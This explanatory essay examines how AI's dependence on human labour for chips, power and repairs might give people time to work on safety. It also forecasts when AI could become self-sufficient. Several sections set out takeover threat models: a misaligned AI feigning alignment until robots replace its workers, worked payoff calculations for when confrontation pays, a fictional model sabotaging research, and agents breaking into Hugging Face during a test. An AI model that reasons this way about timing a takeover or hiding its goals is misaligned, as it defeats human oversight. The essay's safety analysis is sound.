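# Using the period of AI physical dependence as a window for safety

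## What AI still needs people for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that runs on physical machines. A large AI model runs on many specialised chips in a data centre, which draws electricity from power stations through a grid. People mine the raw materials, run the chip factories, wire the buildings and replace the parts that fail. Physical dependence is AI systems' need for people to build, power, repair and replace their hardware.

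AI's physical dependence on people comes up in AI safety because some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Much of their work goes into alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when unobserved. Nobody yet knows how to do that dependably for very capable systems. Some writers see the period of physical dependence as limited time to solve this problem, and want to use or extend it. Others expect the dependence to last for decades. Still others think it gives false reassurance, because people could lose control while they still do the physical work.

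### The AI production chain

The AI production chain, which covers everything that goes into making and running AI, starts in mines. Globaia's *AI chain*, an interactive map, marks about 400 sites, including Spruce Pine in North Carolina, a source of very pure quartz, and Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a centre of cobalt mining. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* lists some of the workers at this end of the chain: equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, small-scale miners in debt bondage who dig cobalt around Kolwezi, and rural migrants who smelt aluminium in China's Yunnan province and in West Kalimantan, Indonesia.

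Silicon producers grow large crystals and slice them into wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. A fab, or chip factory, then etches circuits into the wafers using lithography machines, which print patterns with light. Very few firms can do this work at the highest level. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the most advanced lithography, TSMC of Taiwan is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms supplies the fast memory that goes with them. None of these companies could make advanced chips alone. American chip designers need Asian fabs, the fabs need foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers need specialised parts from abroad.

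*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a discussion between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip fab and that people stay on to fix them. Much of what those people know, such as the settings a particular machine needs to prevent a certain fault, is not in any manual. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor employee vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on exactly this knowledge because doing so is profitable.

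AI also needs people to build data centres and their power supply. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that a megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled work, and a megawatt of new generating capacity about 6, plus 0.05 for transmission lines. At those rates, a one-gigawatt site with an equally large new power supply would take roughly 11,000 person-years of work from electricians, pipefitters, welders, cooling technicians and labourers. An apprentice in these trades needs four to five years to finish training.

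Once built, a data centre needs constant repair, and so do the grid and the cables that connect it to its users. Lee mentions the workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic lines and move through crawl spaces to connect them. Nearly all internet traffic between continents passes through undersea cables, which ships' crews repair. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) counts roughly 600 of these cable systems. Humanoid robots might one day take over such jobs, but according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, most of today's cannot do much useful work.

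### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the point at which AI could do without all of these people. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they had enough machinery to keep maintaining and copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. That machinery includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

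To pass, the AI systems would immediately have to keep the power on, using robots to repair power plants, cooling systems and buildings as they wear out. At first they might multiply without new hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protection against events such as geomagnetic storms, which can disable power grids. Cotra says today's systems lack these abilities. She thinks AI will more likely than not acquire them, and the machinery to use them, within ten years, while Lee's median guess is fifty years.

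An AI could have the abilities to replace people before it has the machinery to do so. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, a cryptocurrency news item, relays an earlier test by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who asked whether an AI could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and someone had loaded it into a robot body. His test assumes the body, while Cotra's requires the robots to be already at work. She imagines an AI system that could run the whole chain, but companies have not put it in charge, so people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI might fail to build robots fast enough to save the grid it runs on, though she allows that it might find some creative way out.

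Cotra considers this reliance on deployment a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to hand over the work as soon as AI can do it, and the definition makes it clear that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. Reliance on deployment also means that two countries could use the same AI model, but only the one that had filled its mines and factories with robots would be close to self-sufficiency. A law or a business decision about robots can therefore change the date of self-sufficiency without any change to the AI.

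### The minimum human workforce

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and a lot could happen before AI reaches it. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee consider weaker milestones, which differ in how many people AI would still need. The minimum human workforce is the smallest number of people needed to keep a given population of AI systems running. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that AI depends on, count the people in it, and track the number as it shrinks.

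She distinguishes between AI needing a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 workers because a workforce of millions, spread over many countries, would be hard for any hostile AI to bribe or threaten. If it needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

The number doesn't measure skill, which matters as much. Cotra describes people with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears, doing unskilled work while an AI system tells them where to put their hands. In such AI-directed labour, the AI has the knowledge, and almost any able-bodied person can replace any other. Lee thinks a society run this way might be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing to tolerate it.

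Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people that would take. Cotra pictures millions of robots, with some thousands of humans handling the remaining tasks. Lee thinks those tasks are too scattered for so few people. If a mine in Chile can automate 99% of a job, someone still has to be at that mine to do the other 1%, and the same is true of many other places. He again estimates that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people. They may disagree partly because they have AI populations of different sizes in mind. A small one using stored chips and spare parts would need far fewer people, at least until the stores ran out.

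A later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence measures the same progress by how far production would fall if all the people left, instead of by headcount. In every major sector, it would still fall by 100%. This is true even of a highly mechanised industry like farming. Without tractors and harvesters, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall to nothing, because the machines would stand idle. Cotra calls the first point at which machines produce anything at all unaided adequacy. Parity comes when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Adequacy in the AI production chain is close to self-sufficiency, but a chain that kept running while its equipment slowly wore out would be adequate without being self-sufficient. People might also remain useful to AI for some time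 after it had stopped needing them.

Nor does the need have to shrink evenly. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine-run industry in space, *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) 

describes a dependence that declines in stages: such an industry would make its bulky materials on the spot early on and go on importing its most complex parts from Earth for a long time.

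### Human leverage

Human leverage is people's ability to change what AI systems do by granting or withholding something those systems need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models it as a bargain over resources. The model places an AI's independence on a scale from 0, where it produces nothing without human cooperation, to 1, where it produces just as much alone. An AI at 0.7 would lose 30% of its output if people stopped cooperating, so if it cared nothing for them, it would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep them cooperating. At 1, such an AI would give up nothing. Mohseni also counts as leverage the losses people could impose on the AI if bargaining broke down, and this leverage can outlast the AI's dependence on people.

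AI's dependence on people in general gives any one person little leverage. Mohseni shows that if an AI system can get the same work from several interchangeable groups, they can underbid each other until none of them gains from the deal. People have leverage when they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or when suppliers act together. AI-directed labour would therefore weaken that leverage even if the workforce remained large.

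### Extinction, takeover and lesser harm

People who argue about AI's dependence on humans often conflate human extinction, a takeover in which people survive as workers, and serious harm without a takeover. Only extinction requires self-sufficient AI, and even that claim needs a qualification.

AI systems that killed everyone too early would, in Cotra's words, be "taking themselves down with us". This prospect deters only a system whose goals require it to keep existing. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked with a team that looked for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer lists the ability to keep running without human support among four things the AI would need, because some people would survive the initial collapse of society. A pathogen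 that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could revive the species. Vermeer's requirement is weaker than Cotra's, because the AI would have to keep working only until the last survivors were dead, without having to copy itself forever.

Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) offers rough guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of all people on average. One reason it gives for AI to spare people is that human allies would be valuable during a transitional period. Extinction could still follow. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI already in control would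 have no need to hurry.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that serious harm without takeover can begin with a system that does exactly what its human user wants. They distinguish recoverable disasters from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild civilisation. AI need not be self-sufficient to cause either. A collapse before self-sufficiency would probably stop the AI systems too, since it would break up the workforce that keeps them running, but that would do little to help the people living through it.

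### The window

The window is the time between AI becoming able to attempt a takeover and AI becoming self-sufficient. As a length:

W = (date of self-sufficiency) − (date AI could attempt a takeover)

The window is the period in which AI systems could make a serious bid for control but would still need people. It may never exist. If, for example, AI became self-sufficient in 2034 and able to attempt a takeover in 2036, the window's length, W, would be minus two years, and people would have no necessary labour left to withhold by the time the danger arrived. If both happened in 2034, W would be zero. Self-sufficiency could conceivably come first because companies have commercial reasons to automate mines, fabs and power plants, and running a fab takes different abilities from outmanoeuvring governments and armies.

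A longer window does not always mean more safety. W grows if automation of the production chain slows, but it also grows if AI able to attempt a takeover arrives earlier. If better security delayed such AI by three years, W would be three years shorter, but people would be better off.

Both dates are also hard to pin down, so governments could enter or leave the window without noticing. Near the closing date, Cotra expects a period when robots are everywhere, a few people still do some tasks, and no one can tell how replaceable those people are. The opening date is even vaguer. Cotra considered directly forecasting when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but preferred to forecast self-sufficiency, partly because it is so unclear what counts as a takeover.

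## The view that dependence buys time but not safety

Some researchers who fear an AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra among them, treat physical dependence as a protection that will run out. Put together, their statements make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that kills or cripples the people who maintain it destroys itself. In the words of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI).
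2. AI is not self-sufficient now. According to Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note from a philanthropic funder, today's systems are "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".
3. It probably will be. Cotra's January essay in Planned Obsolescence rates this "more likely than not within ten" years.
4. Until then, people keep options that they will later lose. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage at which "it would be trivial for AI systems to take over the world".
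5. So people should use the time. "We certainly shouldn't wait to implement alignment and control measures", Cotra writes in the January essay, until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

### What the premises rest on

The claim that AI would destroy itself rests on the fact that machines wear out. AI Impacts points out that the chips in data centres last only about five to seven years. Engineers pass on much of the skill needed to replace these chips through apprenticeship. An AI could try to learn it all, but until it had practised every step, it would be relying on untested skills to survive. Robot hands as good as human ones would not be enough, since people already have such hands and still have to learn a trade.

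The AI might not need every skill at first, though. In *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an online discussion, one contributor argues that a data centre could run for a decade without maintenance if it kept many of its drives as spares and stored extra copies of its data. Spare drives would not help if a transformer outside the building failed, and an AI without robots would have no way to repair it. Dependence therefore protects people well while robots are few, but less once an AI has enough robots and spare parts to last until it can make its own, which could happen before full self-sufficiency.

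The premise also requires an AI that cares about the distant future. AI Impacts accepts this but replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. That makes a suicidal attack less likely, though AI Impacts notes that some humans commit murder-suicide.

That AI is not self-sufficient now is the safest of the premises, since people still run the mines, fabs and power stations.

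The forecast that AI will become self-sufficient is more open to dispute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said she expects that in the early 2030s AI will outdo the best human experts at any job that can be done from a computer. Such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and within a year or two those robots might run and repair the chip factories and gather their raw materials. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would add more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself.

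In his conversation with Cotra, Lee puts the chance that AI will become self-sufficient within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never will at 10 to 20%. If it does take more than twenty years, people have longer to prepare, but the advice to use the time still holds, because there is no deadline only if AI never becomes self-sufficient.

The weakest premise is that people keep their options until AI is self-sufficient. They would have few afterwards. By the stage that Cotra calls supremacy, people would have no labour worth withholding and no armed forces of their own, since every country would rely on an automated military. But they could lose their options much earlier, if AI systems came to control governments or the workers themselves. Coefficient Giving cites Cotra for the claim that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for "any durable AI takeover", but her essay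 makes that claim only about extinction. She adds that AI systems could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems lack, perhaps in secret, so she wants safeguards in place long before the milestone.

### Temporary and permanent protection

Some people find the same dependence much more reassuring. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard argues that more intelligent systems better understand their own limits and their reliance on the world around them. On this view, even a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI with a single pointless goal, should help humanity thrive, because trying to replace people would mean risking its own existence on a system it could never fully understand.

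On this argument, an AI that killed its maintainers too early would die with them, and waiting would never remove that danger. The argument includes the risk of replacing people but leaves out the risk of keeping them, even though they might switch the AI off or build a rival. It also depends on the AI replacing people in a single untested step. Companies are more likely to replace workers task by task, for profit, and fix problems as they go. By the time an AI had to decide whether it still needed people, it might have years of evidence from factories that ran without them.

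### Three uses for the time

The most obvious use of the time is alignment research, much of which AI may do. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI in their safety work as it improves. Checking everything the AI produces slows the research, but people who stop checking may hand a misaligned AI the power to take over.

According to Rob Wiblin's summary of his interview with Cotra, she thinks there may be a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful AI. Developers would have to redirect AI labour towards safety in that time. AI could stay physically dependent on people for longer, because an AI that nobody can control might still need people to mend its power lines. A long period of physical dependence therefore does not guarantee a long time for safety research.

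A second proposal is to monitor physical infrastructure. AI Impacts argues that it would be much easier to tell whether a superintelligent AI was making chips or running its own power grid than whether it was lying about its goals. An AI that practised living without people would therefore probably be noticed. Cotra suggests looking for early moves of this kind even from current models, since any model that attempted a takeover would have to become more self-sufficient. But commercial automation could hide the practice, because an AI used by a chipmaker to run its fab would learn how to run one without doing anything suspicious.

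The third and least developed proposal is to keep people in the industrial jobs that AI cannot do without. Coefficient Giving comes closest to it in its note, where it asks whether people can strengthen AI's reliance on them. (The note prints "reliability", evidently a slip.) It also asks whether regulation, logistics or supply chains could open a meaningful gap, in chipmaking for instance, between what AI can do and what companies use it to do. Slowing the robots by law would be a more drastic way to open that gap.

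Human jobs matter to the note's argument because, at present, AI would mostly have to act through people to do physical harm, and the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. Capable robots would remove that check. The note cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. A shortage of data seems to be holding these models back, and it could ease quickly as companies put more robots to work.

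Coefficient Giving finds plenty of technical research on robots, but says that work on what the results mean for self-sufficiency, the speed of AI progress, competition between countries and catastrophic risk is "almost entirely absent". It names a RAND report, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, as one of the few exceptions. This is a funder's impression of the field and not a count, because the note is an invitation to apply for funding and its list of existing work is only a snapshot. However, a funder looking for people to support has good reason to know how few work on these questions.

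### Would a misaligned AI wait?

Dependence gives a misaligned AI a reason to delay an attack, but not to give up its goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to King Lear's, who divided his kingdom according to how much each daughter said she loved him. While people can still retrain or shut down a misaligned AI, its best course is to appear aligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that has learned to tamper with its own reward signal and wants to keep doing so. It would need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and might seek control over much of the economy to secure them. It would have to hide what it was doing until it had a workable plan for gaining that control.

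A simple model shows how dependence affects the timing. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns a reward r in every time step while it runs. It values each step at γ times the one before, and people shut it down with probability p per step. If it never confronts them, it can expect a total of:

V(never) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

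If it confronts them at once, it pays a one-off cost C and then runs forever:

V(now) = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50r and confrontation 99r − C, so the AI confronts people unless it would lose more than about 49r by doing so. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that conditions never change. Under those assumptions the AI should act immediately or never, because waiting only adds to the risk of shutdown.

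An AI that depends on people may gain by waiting to attack until it no longer needs them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack today would leave the AI without maintenance workers, so that it would break down after 12 steps, but that in 24 steps it will have robots to maintain it forever. Ignoring the cost C, attacking today is worth about 11r, never attacking about 50r, and waiting 24 steps before attacking about 80r. While it needed people, the AI would behave as observers would expect an aligned one to, so good behavior during the window of dependence is weak evidence of safety.

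An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has more reason to attack immediately. If the chance of shutdown rises to 20% per step, waiting and never attacking are each worth only about 5r, while attacking immediately, which would bring twelve steps of freedom if it worked, is still worth 11r. But if an immediate attack had less than about a 46% chance of success, the AI would do better to keep cooperating.

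*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a non-mathematical argument that an AI might act early. Further training might change the AI's goals, or its developers might replace it with another model, and either risk could push it to attempt a takeover before it was ready. Readers disagreed about how likely this is. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to behave quite rationally. Another thought the first systems able to try might not be especially rational, so some would act too early and others would wait too long. A third pointed out that an AI too weak to take over has other ways to pursue its goals.

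An AI facing replacement might also make no visible attempt to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional misaligned model in 2028 called CoCo-Q. It knows it is too weak to take over, so it mostly does what its developers ask, but it occasionally sabotages research that could expose it. Nobody discovers its misalignment, and its more capable successor takes control. An AI like this might hope that its successor will share its goals or reward its help, although Redwood Research doubts that either is a good bet. Redwood suggests that developers offer such models payment, held by a foundation, for revealing their misalignment. That would be another way to use the time, and it wouldn't depend on the AI making a mistake.

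People's own efforts could also make an attempt happen sooner. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies theories of war between states to conflict between people and AI. When one side is gaining power, the other has a reason to fight before it falls too far behind, and the rising side may foresee this and strike first. If robots are making people less necessary, people are the declining side. The harder people use their advantage while it lasts, the more reason a misaligned AI has to act before it is self-sufficient. An early attempt would be more likely to fail than a later one, but it could still do great harm.

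A failed attempt could at least serve as a warning. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player famous for charging in too soon, argues that a badly flawed AI might attack early and frighten countries into cooperating, which would spoil the plans of more patient systems. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that today's models have very uneven abilities, so one might overestimate itself. Readers later remarked that the post seemed to describe the events of July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, so the break-in, though alarming, was hardly an attempt to take over the world.

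*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that most warnings will be unclear in this way and will come from AI too weak to win. Companies may draw the wrong lesson from them. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed smarter AI to defend it. The supplement also cites COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still going on around the world in August 2025.

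A period of dependence without any warnings also poses a danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control, and that apparent success at alignment could make governments and companies complacent.

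## The view that dependence will last for decades

The length of the window depends on when AI becomes self-sufficient, and forecasts of that date are decades apart. Cotra's median is ten years, though she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that even five was possible. Lee's median is fifty years. Their views are closer than their medians are, because Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. He doubts that it would have enough bodies by then.

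### Why robots might be slow

Lee bases his forecast largely on robots he has written about. About six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits slowed their spread. He draws a similar lesson from Waymo's driverless cars. Ten years ago their software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects the company to need years to build enough cars and win regulators' approval.

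Humanoid robots have further to go. They can dance, which is hard for people but takes fairly simple physics for a machine. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the hand must apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots can use different senses, as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

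Lee worries about upkeep as much as about hands. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out will never pay for itself. Even after someone builds a prototype that matches a person, Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable copies. It is hard to tell how far off that prototype is. As Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, outsiders see little of robotics except demonstration videos, and a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

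A simpler machine can often do most of the job. A robot bolted to a factory floor needs no legs if a person sets the box of parts beside it. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand the operation. Since the remaining tasks are scattered around the world, this could keep many people necessary for a long time. The argument fits how factories work now, but it depends on general-purpose robots staying much more expensive than a simple machine with a human helper.

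### Chip factories and institutions

*The Silicon Leash*, a blog post about superintelligent AI, estimates that such a system would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least ten to twenty years. Even with enough robots, an AI would still have to know how to run a chip factory. ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing its most advanced lithography machines, which need parts from over 5,000 suppliers. A leading chip factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

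The post's best evidence concerns chip engineers' know-how. TSMC and Samsung use the same ASML machines and have comparable research budgets. Yet in 2025 more than 90% of the chips from one of TSMC's most advanced processes worked, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. Samsung has been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019. The post infers that an AI that seized control by force would lose this know-how, because nobody can extract it from unwilling engineers.

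But TSMC has good reason to hide its methods from Samsung and much less reason to hide them from an AI it uses to raise its output. An AI that had helped run TSMC's machines for years before any takeover could have learned much of what the engineers know. ASML's 17 years are also a poor guide, because ASML had to invent its machine, and an AI would have existing machines to copy. The post's estimate of ten to twenty years is a judgement and is not calculated from these figures.

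*The Silicon Leash* is also more pessimistic than its title suggests. It predicts that AI will automate about 70% of service work by 2035 but only about 30% of physical work. Unemployed office workers would buy less and companies would cancel investments, which could leave chip fabs running below 50 to 60% of capacity, a level they cannot survive for long. AI might then depend on an industry that its own arrival had ruined, so the post proposes a bargain between AI and people to keep the economy running.

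Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs an industrial start-up, also expects physical constraints to hold AI back. In a podcast interview, he gave the example of an AI that can design a vast structure to capture the sun's energy but would still need bulldozers before it could build a bulldozer factory, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026).

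Other sceptics emphasise institutions more than machinery. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. They build on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

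Kapoor and colleagues give no date for self-sufficient AI, and their argument applies to it only if mines, grids and fabs change as slowly as medicine does. They also want institutions to adapt faster. They ask how drug testing could become quicker, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If reformers like them succeed, institutions will slow automation less.

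### Cotra's replies

Cotra expects the AI industry, which she considers lightly regulated and eager to automate, to move faster than medicine. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies could take over the work of a supplier that was slow to automate. She thinks that by the time AI can do everything self-sufficiency requires, earlier AI will already be running much of the production chain, and companies will quickly switch to the newest models. This seems more plausible for chip design than for power lines, which often belong to regulated utilities.

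Cotra and Lee also discussed whether automating a fab would be profitable. Lee pointed out that the owner would save thousands of salaries, but the fab might not run much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply. She expects the shortage to worsen within a year or two. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the engineers' unwritten knowledge is the scarce resource. Cotra thinks that even without training on that knowledge, AI might become good enough at reading textbooks and experimenting to work out an unfamiliar task by trial and error. It would do the task badly at first, but production would continue.

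Cotra's answer to Lee's scattered last 1% is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with methods designed for each. Models learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, after companies trained them on a very broad range of material. Cotra expects physical work to go the same way, from single-purpose factory machines through self-driving cars to robots that can handle surprises. Nobody would then have to automate each part of the mining industry separately. The obvious obstacle is the shortage of robot data described in Coefficient Giving's note, since companies cannot download a pipefitter's experience as they downloaded text.

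Cotra also suspects that poor control software limits today's humanoids more than poor bodies do. Epoch AI points out that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers, which is some evidence for this. If Cotra is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without changes to their hardware. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she calls the software-engineering forecasts she had made only a month earlier much too conservative. But that error is weak evidence about robots, because the forecasts concerned work done on a computer.

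Robots may not be the only way for AI to end its physical dependence. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks a wholly new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, estimates how quickly robots could multiply once AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. In an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more of themselves, so physical production grows at an accelerating rate. Forethought expects the explosion to begin with AI directing human workers and reorganising the firms that employ them, a stage at which AI would still need people. Forethought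 guesses that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about ten times.

Autonomous robot factories would end that need. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network could reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. The last stage in Forethought's scheme is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Small things are quicker to make, so Forethought uses living things to estimate the maximum speed of reproduction. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

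Forethought estimates that early robot factories would double the number of robots in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of their buildings and machinery, so if all of that output had been new buildings and machinery, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Expert AI management might make this two to four times faster. Another method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this estimate because such rapid growth would require building new factories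 in a hurry, then shortens it because AI would replace expensive human labour, and arrives at about a year.

Both methods make generous assumptions. Food, fuel and medicine make up much of American manufacturing output, and the factories that produce them could not simply switch to making robots. No one can yet buy a robot that does the work of six people. Forethought's estimate therefore describes what might happen after engineers solve the problems behind Lee's fifty-year forecast, but does not predict when they will solve them.

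Robot production is growing more slowly at present. Epoch AI estimates that output doubles about every three years on average across five kinds of robot, though the rates vary widely:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
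| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The timeline depends heavily on the doubling time. Growing from a million useful robots to 100 million requires between six and seven doublings. That would take less than seven years at Forethought's rate, twenty at Epoch AI's average and forty at the rate of the last doubling.

Humanoid production may not keep doubling every six months, because it started from almost nothing. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision gears, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation needs six gears of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Epoch AI expects gear production to rise, since the gears are much easier to make than chips and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily.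 Gear makers' current plans could support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and a surge in demand could raise that to between 5 and 15 million.

Manufacturers are already planning on that scale. According to *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026), Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid, and Elon Musk hopes to produce a million a year. If an Optimus needed as many gears as the robot in Epoch AI's calculation, a million robots would require twice the world's current supply.

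In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, robots become so useful that demand surges at the end of 2027. Factories could then plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five more years at that rate would add 25 to 50 million. Cotra thinks that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee has 100 million or a billion in mind. So if robots become useful very soon, a shortage of them would not rule out Cotra's date. Epoch AI also leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

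### How long the window might be

The window's opening date is hard to forecast directly, so a forecast of AI's research ability can stand in for it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast in November, uses the term to mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The forecasters moved their predictions earlier mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

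Assume that such an AI could also attempt a takeover, and that it arrives in mid-2027. With Cotra's and Lee's medians both counted from the start of 2026, the window's length, W, is:

W (Cotra) = 2036 − 2027.5 = 8.5 years

W (Lee) = 2076 − 2027.5 = 48.5 years

The assumption could easily be wrong, because doing research and outmanoeuvring governments take different skills. If AI needed three more years before it could attempt a takeover, Cotra's window would shrink by about a third, to 5.5 years, but Lee's would hardly change.

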